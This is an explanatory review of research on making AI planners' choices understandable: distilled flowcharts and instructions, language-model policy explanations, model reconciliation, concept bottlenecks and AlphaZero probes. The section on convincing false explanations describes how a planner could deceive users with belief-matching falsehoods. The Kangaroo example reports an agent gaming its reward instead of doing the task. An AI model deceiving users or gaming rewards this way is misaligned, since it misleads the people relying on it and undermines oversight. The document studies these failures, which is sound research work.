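When the large rewards are at the top, the rule is to open top-level nodes until a 48 appears. Each of the six has a one-in-four chance of holding a 48, so the player finds a 48 in 82% of rounds. In the other 18%, the player opens all six top nodes and keeps going, because the rule tests for the highest level among the nodes still hidden. That leads to the middle and bottom levels, where clicks cost more than they are worth. A rule that stopped after the sixth top node would score about 39.7, so more than half of the small loss comes from the wording of that test.

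When the large rewards are at the bottom, the rule is to open all three nodes on level 1 and then move. The best of the three is worth 31.5 points on average, and subtracting 3 points for the clicks leaves 28.5. Part of the loss comes from continuing to click after finding a 48. Stopping then would save 0.7 points per round.

With equal rewards, the rule is more complicated. The player opens nodes on levels 1 and 2, always on the route that looks best so far, until a 10 appears. The player then uses the next two clicks on the top-level nodes above that 10. The player stops if the best route now passes through the 10 and otherwise goes back to the lower levels.

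This last rule earns only 75% of the teacher's return, partly because AI-Interpret stops at the first rule that meets the requirement, here 70%. In a separate test on the same task, rules from only eight recorded rounds averaged 91%, so the vocabulary could express a better strategy, although those rules varied from one attempt to the next.

### How well people followed the flowcharts

The researchers turned each rule into a flowchart and tested it on people recruited online. One group played ten rounds with the flowchart, and a control group played without it. Click agreement is the share of a player's clicks that the rule would allow, with a deduction for stopping too early. The expected score is the value of the best route when the player stops clicking, minus the fees. Hidden nodes count as zero, their average value.

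| Task | Players without / with flowchart | Median click agreement | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rewards at the top | 78 / 79 | 46.6% / 74.1% | 33.25 / 36.80 | 28.41 / 34.47 |
| Large rewards at the bottom | 70 / 76 | 44.7% / 65.7% | 22.85 / 24.45 | 22.75 / 24.02 |
| Equal rewards | 60 / 59 | 33.5% / 54.0% | 4.00 / 6.20 | 4.17 / 5.95 |

Click agreement was significantly higher with the flowchart in all three tasks. The score was significantly higher in the first and third tasks but not in the second (p = 0.14). The researchers attribute the second result to people tending to check the nearest rewards first even without the flowchart, which is correct when the large rewards are at the bottom.

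The third flowchart needed far more preparation than the others. Players practised answering its questions before the test, and the flowchart appeared one question at a time. The session took 51 minutes on average, compared with about ten for the other two tasks, and the researchers excluded 30 of the 149 people for needing four or more attempts at a quiz. Even with this training, only a quarter of the flowchart group had a click agreement above 80%, whereas nearly half did in the first task.

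The researchers report that players in the first task reached 92.1% of the teacher's score with the flowchart and 83.2% without it. They calculated these figures by dividing the players' median scores by the teacher's mean score. Using the players' mean scores instead gives 86% and 71%, because some very low scores pull those means down.

Mean scores show how much is lost when the planner is reduced to a rule, and how much more is lost when people follow that rule. In the first task, the rule loses 2% of the planner's score and people lose a further 12%. The losses are 6% and 15% in the second task, and 25% and 12% in the third. The loss from rule to person was similar in all three tasks, but the loss from planner to rule was much larger in the third, where the best strategy is the most complicated. The third rule was probably still the hardest to follow, since people needed much more training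 to get the same result.

The groups also had different incentives, since flowchart players earned a bonus for following the flowchart and control players earned one for their score. The agreement figures therefore measure how well people can follow a rule when paid to, and they may follow it less closely without the bonus.

A fourth experiment compared the flowcharts with teaching by feedback. After each round, players in the feedback group learned whether the monkey's first move had been on the best route. If it hadn't, they had to wait, with longer waits for worse mistakes. Across the three tasks, the 214 flowchart players had a median click agreement of 49.8%, compared with 34.9% for the 226 feedback players. The median score was 20.10 for flowchart players and 14.25 for feedback players. These medians pool tasks with very different score ranges, and the means were closer, at 20.58 and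 16.84. Flowchart players scored significantly higher when the large rewards were at the top and when all rewards were equal, but there was no detectable difference in scores when the large rewards were at the bottom (p = 0.94).

This comparison gave the flowcharts an advantage because their users could see the strategy throughout, while the feedback group had to work it out from comments on the monkey's move that did not mention the clicks. The result shows that a written strategy is more useful than this kind of feedback over ten rounds, but not that people learn more from the written strategy.

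### Whether AI-Interpret has to drop behaviour

The researchers tested whether AI-Interpret needed to drop records selectively by comparing it with LPP alone and with a version that dropped records at random. They used the three tasks and a fourth with a different set of rewards, and supplied 8, 64 or 128 recorded rounds. Each method had ten attempts at every combination of task and number of rounds, for a total of 120.

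AI-Interpret found a rule in all 120 cases. LPP alone, which drops no records, found one in 26, and dropping records at random found one in 40, including 27 for the task with large rewards at the top. AI-Interpret's rules averaged 87% of the teacher's return, compared with 31% for random dropping and 20% for LPP alone, counting each failure as zero. Random dropping did only slightly better than no dropping, so most of AI-Interpret's benefit must come from choosing the right records to drop.

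AI-Interpret's rules were short, averaging 2.75 nodes per tree, but they drew on only 59% of the teacher's recorded clicks. For the task with large rewards at the bottom, they drew on 53%, although they earned 93% to 95% of the teacher's return. As with VIPER, the rules are more useful to someone who wants to play well than to someone who wants to know why the teacher made a particular click, because AI-Interpret may well have left that click out.

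### What the researchers did by hand, and step-by-step instructions

People still did much of the work in this automatic discovery. The researchers used their knowledge of the game to write a grammar that generated 14,206 tests. They also translated the tests in the finished rules into plain questions, and reworded the flowcharts after trying them on pilot players. The need for a teacher also limited the size of the game, since standard methods cannot compute one for games with more than 20 to 30 nodes, though later hierarchical methods can handle thousands.

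A practical drawback of this kind of flowchart is that the player has to think of a node to click, check it against the questions, and start again if the answer is no. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* describes an algorithm that turns AI-Interpret's rules into ordered steps. It splits a rule into chains of tests joined by "and" and uses the teacher's recorded rounds to find the order in which the chains apply. It then looks for a test that changes from false to true at the switch from one chain to the next, and uses it as an "until" condition. After removing tests that make the recorded clicks less probable, it fills in sentence templates from a dictionary written for the task.

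For the task with large rewards at the top, the resulting rule is to open top-level nodes until they are all open or the largest reward has appeared. The original rule lacked the first of these stopping conditions.

The researchers first checked that people find steps easier to follow than a flowchart, using the complicated strategy from the equal-rewards task. They gave the flowchart to 21 people and instructions written by hand by the researchers to another 21. To test comprehension alone, they replaced the technical terms with colours and did not tell participants that the numbers were rewards. Mean click agreement was 85.2% with the instructions and 68.8% with the flowchart, and a round took 21 and 32 seconds respectively. The difference in expected score was not significant.

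A second experiment tested automatically generated instructions on 109 participants in two more realistic tasks. In one, people planned a road trip and paid a fee to look up hotel prices. In the other, they chose a mortgage by looking at interest rates for different periods. The instructions were to check the most distant hotels or the latest interest rates first. Participants could ignore this advice, and both groups earned bonuses for results, so their incentives did not differ as they had in the earlier experiments. People given the instructions chose the cheapest mortgage 81% of the time, compared with 47% for people without them. Their average road-trip score was also higher, at 276 compared with 237, even though only half of their look-ups followed the advice.

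Human judgement still shaped these instructions. The researchers tried several wordings in pilot studies and kept the one that people complied with most. They could not tell whether participants understood why the advice was good or simply followed it.

### Describing strategies that people already use

With some changes, the same tools can describe how people plan. Human-Interpret, the algorithm in *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, uses records of people playing the clicking game to describe the strategies they appear to be using. It groups similar click sequences and fits a simple probabilistic policy to each group. AI-Interpret then finds a rule for each policy, and the step-by-step algorithm and a dictionary turn the rule into sentences. Human-Interpret repeats this with different numbers of groups and keeps the set of strategies that best balances fit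 and simplicity.

AI-Interpret only requires a rule to earn a minimum return, which isn't enough when the rule has to describe a particular person's strategy. If that person's strategy earns 1% of the best possible return, a rule that earns 50% would easily pass but would describe a different strategy. Human-Interpret therefore compares the rule's return with that of the policy it describes, and allows them to differ by up to 20% of the best possible return.

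The researchers tested the method on 180 people playing a version of the game with large rewards at the end of each route. In an earlier study, a team that included two of the same researchers spent about 120 days going through the same data by hand and found 79 strategies. Human-Interpret took 20 days, including two weeks to analyse the problem and write the vocabulary. The researchers ran it ten times and kept the strategies that appeared in at least seven runs. A typical result contained five strategies, four of which matched the manual list, for a precision of 80%.

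The reported recall of 40% means four of the ten strategies that Human-Interpret had found at least once over many runs. Measured against all 79 strategies, recall would be 5%. However, the four were mostly common strategies, and by the manual count they covered 51% of people's planning steps.

Human-Interpret missed a strategy that people used in about 6% of trials, which was to stop after finding the second-highest reward twice in a row, because its vocabulary had no test for the second-highest reward. It also produced one false strategy, which was very similar to a real one but lacked the condition for stopping early. The researchers think this happened because AI-Interpret had dropped the records that showed people stopping.

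A description can also be accurate but contain almost no information. One of the four matching strategies reads: "Terminate or click on some random nodes and then terminate."

### Language models that put policies into words

Templates produce stiff sentences, and someone has to write a new dictionary for every task. Language models can write more natural explanations without a dictionary, but they may also invent things. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to limit this by giving the language model information from a decision tree, which they train on the policy's choices using DAgger. When someone asks about an action, a program follows the tree for that state and lists the tests on the path. The language model receives this list, a description of the task and a few sample explanations, and writes the explanation.

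One test task was a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. If rubble is in view but the path for an engineer's move checks only which rooms are unexplored, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring for now. This is an interpretation, because that explanation is not in the tree.

The researchers had programmed the strategies themselves, so they knew the true goal behind every action. An expert checked explanations by GPT-4, a model from 2023. Each figure below is the share of 20 explanations that named the right goal. In the "rescue" strategy, the team deals with rubble and victims as it finds them, and in the "search" strategy, it explores everything first.

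| Strategy and type of goal | With the tree path | With sample states and actions | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, long-term | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue, short-term | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Search, long-term | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Search, short-term | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Search, ambiguous | 35% | 0% | 0% |

The tree path helped in most cases, but the long-term goal was still usually wrong in explanations of the search strategy. The overall strategy was correct in 90% of explanations for the same actions. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the next action, and its predictions were most accurate with the tree path in five of the six cases. The exception was short-term goals in the rescue strategy, where 40% of predictions were correct with the tree path and 75% with sample states and actions.

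An explanation can be wrong because the tree differs from the policy or because the language model misreads the tree, and these figures combine the two errors. A newer language model would probably misread the tree less often, but it could not correct a tree that copied the policy badly. In a user study, people predicted the agent's actions more accurately with these explanations than with those from the other methods, and found them about as helpful as an expert's. Zhang and colleagues observed that lay readers had trouble recognising invented facts, so their approval is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

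A language model asked to explain a known action can always produce a sentence that sounds reasonable. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) therefore leaves the action out of the prompt, which prevents explanations that merely restate it. The language model receives only the earlier states, actions and rewards, and has to write an analysis of the decision from those. The researchers train it by trial and error, with rewards from a second trained model.

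A strategy can also be summarised without a distilled student. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses hand-written captioning rules to translate 50 episodes of a policy's behaviour into text, then has a language model summarise the patterns. It generates ten summaries, compares them numerically by meaning, and chooses one of middling closeness to the average, because the closest summaries tend to be too general and the most distant too specific to particular situations.

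They tested this on seven agents in simple grid worlds. The summary for an agent that had to unlock a door gave the usual episode length as 15 to 25 steps, and the measured average was 20.25. The summary for an agent avoiding moving obstacles described unnecessary turns and detours where the obstacles were close together. The summaries largely agreed with those written by six experts and contained no significant fabrications. Users preferred them to video clips of the agents, and recognised an agent from its summary at least as well as from the clips.

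A summary like this can mention habits and weaknesses that a short rule would leave out, but it is harder to check. AI-Interpret can measure a rule's return by playing 100,000 rounds with it. A prose summary doesn't specify an action for every state, so its return can't be measured until a person or another program tries to act on it.

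## How are a planner's choices explained in the user's own concepts?

A decision tree or flowchart covers many situations at once, but a person who has just seen one surprising plan usually wants a reason for that plan in words they already use. How hard it is to give that reason depends on whether anyone can read the planner's model of the task, which describes the starting point, the goal, and what each action requires and does.

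### Correcting the user's picture of the task

A driver who has never heard of the drawbridge will think the village route is a mistake, because the bridge route seems to take only 20 minutes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the person's model. The only correction this driver needs is that crossing takes 25 minutes on average, which raises the bridge route to 35. The driver may also believe that the town centre takes 20 minutes instead of 30, but the explanation doesn't have to correct that error, because the planner's route is best either way.

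The aim is to find the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan look optimal. In symbols, the corrected model M̂ solves

minimise |Γ(M̂) Δ Γ(M_H)|, subject to C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂).

Γ turns a model into a list of facts, M_H is the person's model, and Δ gives the facts found in only one of the two lists. C(π\*, M̂) is the cost of the planner's plan in the corrected model M̂, and C\*(M̂) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The search starts from the person's model and tries single corrections, then larger sets, finding the best plan for each. Every correction must agree with the planner's model.

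A short explanation can stop justifying a plan once the user learns more. In the researchers' example, a mobile robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Its "tuck" action does both, but a new user thinks that tucking moves only the arm and that driving requires neither a tucked arm nor a lowered torso. Telling the user that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify a plan in which the robot picks up a block, tucks, drives and puts the block down. If the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because they expect a separate action for the torso. A more durable explanation tells the user that tucking also lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso. Once the user knows both facts, no other true fact about the robot can make the plan look wrong.

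To test the search, Chakraborti and colleagues deleted facts at random from the models of standard planning problems and treated the result as the person's model. In planetary rover problems, the person lacked ten facts, but one or two corrections were enough. In package delivery problems, the person lacked five facts and needed four or five corrections. The search took much longer when the models differed more. On four block-stacking problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

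These tests measured size and speed, and no real users took part. They also assumed that the planner has a copy of the person's model and that the person is as good as the planner at finding the best plan. There may also be more than one smallest explanation, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory.

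Few people could write down their picture of a task in a planner's format, so Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, try to explain a planner's choices without one. They describe a warehouse robot that sometimes interrupts its deliveries to visit a docking station, where it recharges and where fragile boxes go through a quality check. A new employee finds the detours puzzling, and telling them that the station recharges the robot won't help if they believe the battery is full. Sreedharan and colleagues propose asking other people with similar knowledge to read some facts about the robot, watch one of its moves and say whether the move makes sense. A model trained on their answers then predicts which facts the employee needs. This only works if the other people share the employee's misunderstandings.

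### Giving only as much detail as the question needs

Model reconciliation makes a plan look better than every alternative, but users often ask about only one. If someone asks "Why not go straight there?", the answer only has to rule out that alternative, called the foil. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, look for the simplest description of the task in which the foil fails. They assume that the user's understanding of the task is incomplete but contains nothing false.

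In one example, a rover on Mars plans to return to its lander, recharge, drive to a rock and take a sample. The operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. The operator's understanding of the task may leave out four details: whether the battery is above 25%, above 50% or above 75%, and whether the rover's sample store is full. The explanation needs to include only the 75% threshold, because the rover can't sample a rock unless its battery is above that level. The other three details would make the explanation longer without helping to rule out the direct route.

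The operator's question shows part of what they don't know. Anyone who knew about the 75% requirement would have seen that the direct route fails, so the algorithm can discard every possible picture that includes the requirement. It then searches for facts that rule out the foil in the least detailed pictures that remain. Those facts also work for an operator who knows more, so the algorithm doesn't need to determine exactly what this operator knows.

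The problem gets harder when the user proposes several foils, because each fact may rule out some but not others. Sreedharan and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given number of facts is enough is NP-complete, by relating it to the problem of covering a set with as few subsets as possible. They also studied faster, greedy approximations. They score an explanation by the number of changes it makes to the user's model, without accounting for how familiar the facts are.

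Krarup and colleagues answer foils by planning again. If the driver asks why the plan avoids the bridge, their program adds the constraint that the plan must use it, solves the new problem and shows both plans. The comparison would prove that the bridge route is slower, but the driver would still have to work out why. The approach also lets users keep adding constraints to explore other plans, and they may find that they prefer one of their own.

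### Convincing explanations that are false

By the standard of model reconciliation, an explanation succeeds if the plan looks best to the user afterwards. A false statement can meet that standard. Suppose the planner falsely tells the driver that the bridge road is closed for repairs. Like the true explanation, this is a single correction, and it makes the village route the obvious choice. Chakraborti and colleagues exclude such statements by requiring every correction to agree with the planner's model. They acknowledge that without this requirement the planner could deceive people. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) includes a chapter on how a planner can use the same models of the user to hide goals, deceive and lie.

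The user cannot tell whether the requirement is in force. False explanations may even be easier to accept, since people tend to prefer explanations that fit their existing beliefs, and a program with a model of those beliefs can choose ones to match. A driver who has seen roadworks nearby, for example, would readily believe that the road is closed. The user therefore has to rely on someone who can check each statement against the planner's model or the task itself.

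### Explaining a model that nobody can read

All of these methods need a planner whose model is a list of readable facts, which a game simulator or a neural network doesn't provide. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) requires only a model that can be run. The method puts the model in a state, tries an action, and records the next state and the cost. From many such trials, it works out a few readable facts in the user's vocabulary.

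Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player has to reach keys while avoiding hazards. On the first screen, the plan takes the player down to the lowest level, over a skull with a jump, and on to the key, at a total cost of 20. The user asks why the player doesn't just walk left instead of jumping. When the system simulates this foil, the action "move left" fails next to the skull. The system then looks for a missing precondition, something that must be true for the action to work:

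1. For each concept the user has supplied, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", train a classifier to detect it, using states where it is present and states where it is absent. Add the opposite of each concept to the vocabulary.
2. List all the concepts that are absent from the state where the foil fails.
3. Take random walks from states in the plan or the foil, and try the failed action in the states they reach.
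4. Whenever the action works, cross off any listed concept that is absent there, because the action evidently doesn't need it.
5. Give one of the remaining concepts as the explanation. If none remains, signal that the vocabulary is insufficient.

Being on a ladder is at first a candidate requirement for walking left, since the player next to the skull is not on one. It is ruled out once the player walks left successfully elsewhere without being on a ladder. "No skull on the left" remains a candidate because it is true wherever walking left works. The user learns that the action failed because there was a skull on the left.

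If the method signals that the vocabulary is insufficient, someone has to supply another concept. The researchers suggest highlighting the parts of the screen that most influence the planner, to help the user think of one. But the method can fail to detect a missing concept. If the user had never mentioned the skull, an unrelated concept might happen to be present in every successful trial, and the method would give that concept as the reason.

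Other foils work but cost too much. The researchers added an attack action to the game for illustration, so that a user could ask why the player doesn't attack the skull instead of jumping over it. To answer, the system uses a minimum cost,

C_abs({c₁, …, c_k}, a) = min { C(s, a) : c₁, …, c_k are all true in s }.

This is the minimum cost of action a when the concepts c₁ to c_k are true. For each step of the foil, the algorithm looks for the single concept that gives the highest minimum, then adds up the minimums. If the total does not exceed the plan's cost, it tries again with up to two concepts per step, then three, and so on. In the example, attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, which alone rules out the foil. The system estimates these minimums from samples, so an estimate will be too high if it never samples the state where the action costs least.

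### How confident the system can be

Classifiers make mistakes and the system tries only a sample of states, so Sreedharan and colleagues attach a probability to each explanation. Let q be the probability that a concept is a precondition before a trial, and p the share of all states in which the concept is true. If the action works in a state where the concept is true, and the classifier is perfect, the probability becomes

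q / (q + p(1 − q)).

Starting from q = 0.5, one successful trial raises the probability to 0.83 for a concept that is true in 20% of states. For a concept that is true in 99.95% of states, a hundred successful trials raise it only to 0.51, because the concept would probably have been true in all of them anyway.

The researchers tested four failing foils from Montezuma's Revenge, three on the first screen and one on the fourth. They wrote ten concepts for each screen themselves, and the classifiers for these concepts were 99.72% accurate on average. The search found the correct precondition every time, but its confidence for one foil was only 0.511 because the precondition was true in nearly every state. The appendix reports an average confidence of 0.504 for the three foils on the first screen, so some values may have been lower. Confidence for the foil on the fourth screen was 0.860.

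The search was right despite the low confidence because it had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples. The confidence doesn't reflect this because it is calculated for each concept separately. This is cautious, since the true precondition might not be in the vocabulary at all, but a system that gave only explanations with a confidence above 0.9 would have withheld all four correct answers.

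The simple version of the search is also too strict in practice. Some classifiers occasionally missed a concept that was present, so the search crossed off the correct precondition and ended up with an empty list. The researchers therefore used a version that lowers a concept's probability after each observation that would have eliminated it, and removes the concept only when its probability falls below 0.01.

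In a second set of tests, ordinary users supplied the concepts for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one variant, pushing the box costs 10 instead of 1 unless the player has first turned on a switch. In another, pushing from certain pink cells costs 10. Six students suggested 25 concepts for the switch variant, and seven suggested 38 for the pink-cell variant. The researchers kept 18 of the first set and 32 of the second, and wrote scripts to find examples of each concept. The students' concepts included the ones the explanations needed, and the system's confidence in its cost explanations was above 0.99.

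### Whether people found the explanations useful

Sreedharan and colleagues first tested which explanations people prefer. Twenty students saw foils that fail, with two explanations for each. One named the missing precondition, and the other only showed which action failed and where. Nineteen chose the precondition. Another 20 students saw foils that cost too much, and chose between an explanation using concepts and a list of the cost of each step. The main results say that 16 chose the concepts, but the appendix says 14. In a two-sided binomial test, 16 out of 20 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.012), but 14 could plausibly be (p = 0.12). The students rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs.

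A second study measured whether explanations help people complete a task. Students played the Sokoban variant with the switch, without being told that it had to be on before they pushed the box. If they pushed the box while the switch was off, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group's explanation named the missing precondition. The other group saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influence a trained network. The highlighted parts always included the switch.

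| Explanation | Participants | Average time (seconds) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 43.8 ± 12.6 | 35.9 ± 9.7 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 ± 61.7 | 52.6 ± 11.1 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). The researchers excluded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants did not report looking at the explanation. This could bias the comparison if one kind of explanation was easier to overlook.

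Part of the advantage also comes from the task itself. "The switch must be on" is almost the solution to the puzzle, whereas a highlighted switch leaves the player to guess what to do with it. The study shows that people can quickly use a named precondition, but it didn't test whether they can predict a planner's choices.

These explanations describe the planner's model of the task, not the process that produced its decision. If the planner acts consistently with its model, the explanation also accounts for the decision. If it doesn't, the explanation may be a true account of why the plan is better than the foil but have nothing to do with why the planner chose it. The researchers warn that people could then trust the planner too much.

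### Planners that decide through named concepts

One way to tie an explanation to the actual decision is to make the planner decide using only named concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, one part estimates a value for each concept from the input, and another part makes the decision from those values. A model that identifies birds, for example, might first estimate whether the bird has black wings and whether it is medium-sized. Users can correct a concept's value and see how the decision changes.

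Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied this idea to Atari video games. Their SCoBots agents work in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour. The second uses these to calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. The third chooses an action, using a small neural network that learns by trial and error and that VIPER then distils into a decision tree. An expert can guide training by removing concepts that seem irrelevant, or by adding rewards based on the concepts.

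The tree for Pong showed that the agent moved its paddle according to the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, a flaw nobody had noticed. The strategy worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so their heights are more than 99% correlated. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, the agent did no better than random play. Ordinary deep networks, which play from the screen image, failed in the same way, although saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, suggesting that the networks were playing sensibly. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

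Finding this shortcut depended on readable concepts, but fixing it may not require them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that blanking out everything on the screen except the objects also reduces reliance on the shortcut, without a full set of symbolic concepts.

The tree for Kangaroo showed a different kind of problem. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but the agent stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys, which earned more points. An extra reward for getting closer to the baby led the agent to complete the level.

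### What the bottleneck costs in return

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with deep networks on nine games, after training each for 20 million frames. The table shows average scores (higher is better). The last column comes from an older version of the games. The newer version is harder in one respect, because it repeats the player's previous action a quarter of the time.

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Deep network | Deep network, older version |
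|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 51 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 100 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

SCoBots did about as well as the deep networks or better on the newer version of the games, so there is no sign that using named concepts generally lowers scores. But the deep networks scored far higher on the older version of Asterix and Kangaroo, and the researchers did not report SCoBots' scores on that version. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that agents using named concepts can match a strong deep network. The guided agents also received extra rewards on Kangaroo and Skiing that the deep networks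 did not.

Some losses are visible in the SCoBots results. In Boxing, the score fell from 97 to 69 with expert guidance, which suggests that an expert can remove concepts that turn out to be useful. Without the relations between objects, the trees did worse on six of the nine games, while the neural version did clearly worse on only one because a network can calculate distances and speeds itself.

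The agents also had nearly perfect information about the objects, which a program read from the game's memory. In a separate test, the researchers hid 5% of the objects and randomly shifted the rest by a few pixels. Neural agents trained under these conditions did noticeably worse only on Kangaroo. The limits of the concepts themselves are harder to overcome. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the player has to find a way through a maze, but a list of objects and distances doesn't describe the walls.

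### Later tests and successors

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested whether agents had learned the games or only shortcuts. They changed the games in ways that should make them no harder for people, such as stopping all the cars in a road-crossing game. SCoBots lost 20% of their score overall, less than any other type of agent tested. On a set of 15 changed games, they lost less than 30% on nine, while people improved on 13. Colour changes hardly affected agents that work from lists of objects, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. Named concepts therefore made shortcuts less damaging but did not prevent the agents from learning them.

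Other researchers have focused on the work of specifying concepts. *CDE* (2025) criticises SCoBots and similar methods for needing predefined concepts, which can differ from one task to the next. It uses outlines of objects instead, and treats a vision-language model's output as a fallible guide to those outlines during training. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) extends concept-based methods to teams of agents, and notes that SCoBots' approach does not carry over easily when each agent makes its own decisions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that includes a planner with a concept bottleneck, says the most pressing need is for studies of whether such bottlenecks help people.

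### When a concept's value carries more than its name

A bottleneck explains a decision only if each concept's value means what its name suggests. Suppose a route planner has a concept called "bridge up" whose value, between 0 and 1, is 0.91 when the ring road is clear and 0.93 when it is blocked. A driver would read both as "the bridge is up". But the part of the planner that chooses the road can use the difference. Its choice may then depend on the ring road while the explanation mentions only the bridge, a problem researchers call leakage.

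Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. A concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).

Here C_i is the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i is the model's version of it, and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. A similar definition covers information about other concepts, such as the state of the ring road in the example.

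In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that leakage arises because training usually rewards a component for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. They add a penalty for this. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes evidence that training both parts of the model together causes considerable leakage, even when the concepts are unrelated to one another.

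Checking that the concepts are accurate doesn't rule out leakage, because "bridge up" in the route example would be right every time and still leak. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the model's accuracy on the task with the best accuracy achievable from the true concept values, and counts any surplus as leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the answer and tests whether the model's versions of them predict the answer better than the true values do.

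*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests image classifiers for leakage by shuffling their concepts. If a model relies on what its concepts mean, shuffling them should reduce its accuracy to chance, which is 10% with ten image categories. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but an earlier one that learns concepts without human labels leaked strongly.

These studies concern classifiers, and it is unclear how common leakage is in planners. SCoBots should be less prone to it because they calculate distances and speeds with fixed formulas. The Pong flaw was not leakage in this sense, because the concept measured exactly what its name described, the distance between the paddles. That distance revealed the ball's height only because of how the game works. A tree can expose that kind of shortcut, but not information hidden in the third decimal place of a concept's value.

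Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and a model that has to identify reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly if it can use only the listed concepts. Models with leakage can still be accurate and correctable if they are also trained to give the right answer when someone sets all the concepts by hand. This is a good argument when the concepts are meant to let people correct the model, but a weaker one when they are meant to explain a decision. A planner restricted to an incomplete list may choose worse actions, but its user can see everything the choice depended on, whereas leakage improves the choice by using information that the explanation leaves out.

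## Can people learn concepts that only the machine has?

If a planner chose its action because of something nobody has noticed, an explanation in the user's vocabulary fails, and the user can't supply the missing concept. Chess is a good place to test whether people can learn such a concept from the planner, because the best programs beat every human player, and centuries of games and books record what people already know.

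### Reading known concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so nothing in its training pushed it towards human ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used probes to test whether the network represents such ideas anyway. A probe is a simple formula that estimates a concept's value from the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes for a given position. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training chooses weights that bring the total close to the concept's true value, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero.

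Each concept had to be written as code so that a program could compute its true value for any position. Some concepts, such as king safety and mobility, came from the evaluation formula of the chess engine Stockfish 8. The researchers programmed another 116, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, for every layer of the network and many stages of its training.

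Probes could read many of the concepts from the trained network with high but imperfect accuracy. They did much worse on the raw board or on an untrained network, so the trained network must have learned to compute something close to these concepts. In a separate test, McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference in piece counts alone. The values this implied for each piece settled close to the ones chess players commonly use. But probes show only correlation, so a concept may be readable from the activations even if the network doesn't use it to choose a move.

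A probe can only test whether a network represents a concept that people already know how to calculate. A failed probe doesn't show what the network represents instead. For most concepts, probe accuracy rose over the first half of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off or fell, which suggested to McGrath and colleagues that their list mainly covered what the earlier layers compute. They also broke the activations of later layers into recurring patterns without using labels, and could not explain most of the patterns. They end their paper by asking whether people could learn something new from the network.

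### Finding a concept without a label

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find out whether people can learn such concepts in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and published a revised version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Their method uses AlphaZero's own search instead of human labels. The search compares many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers assume that it often chooses a line because that line increases or avoids some concept, and they look for that concept in the network's activations.

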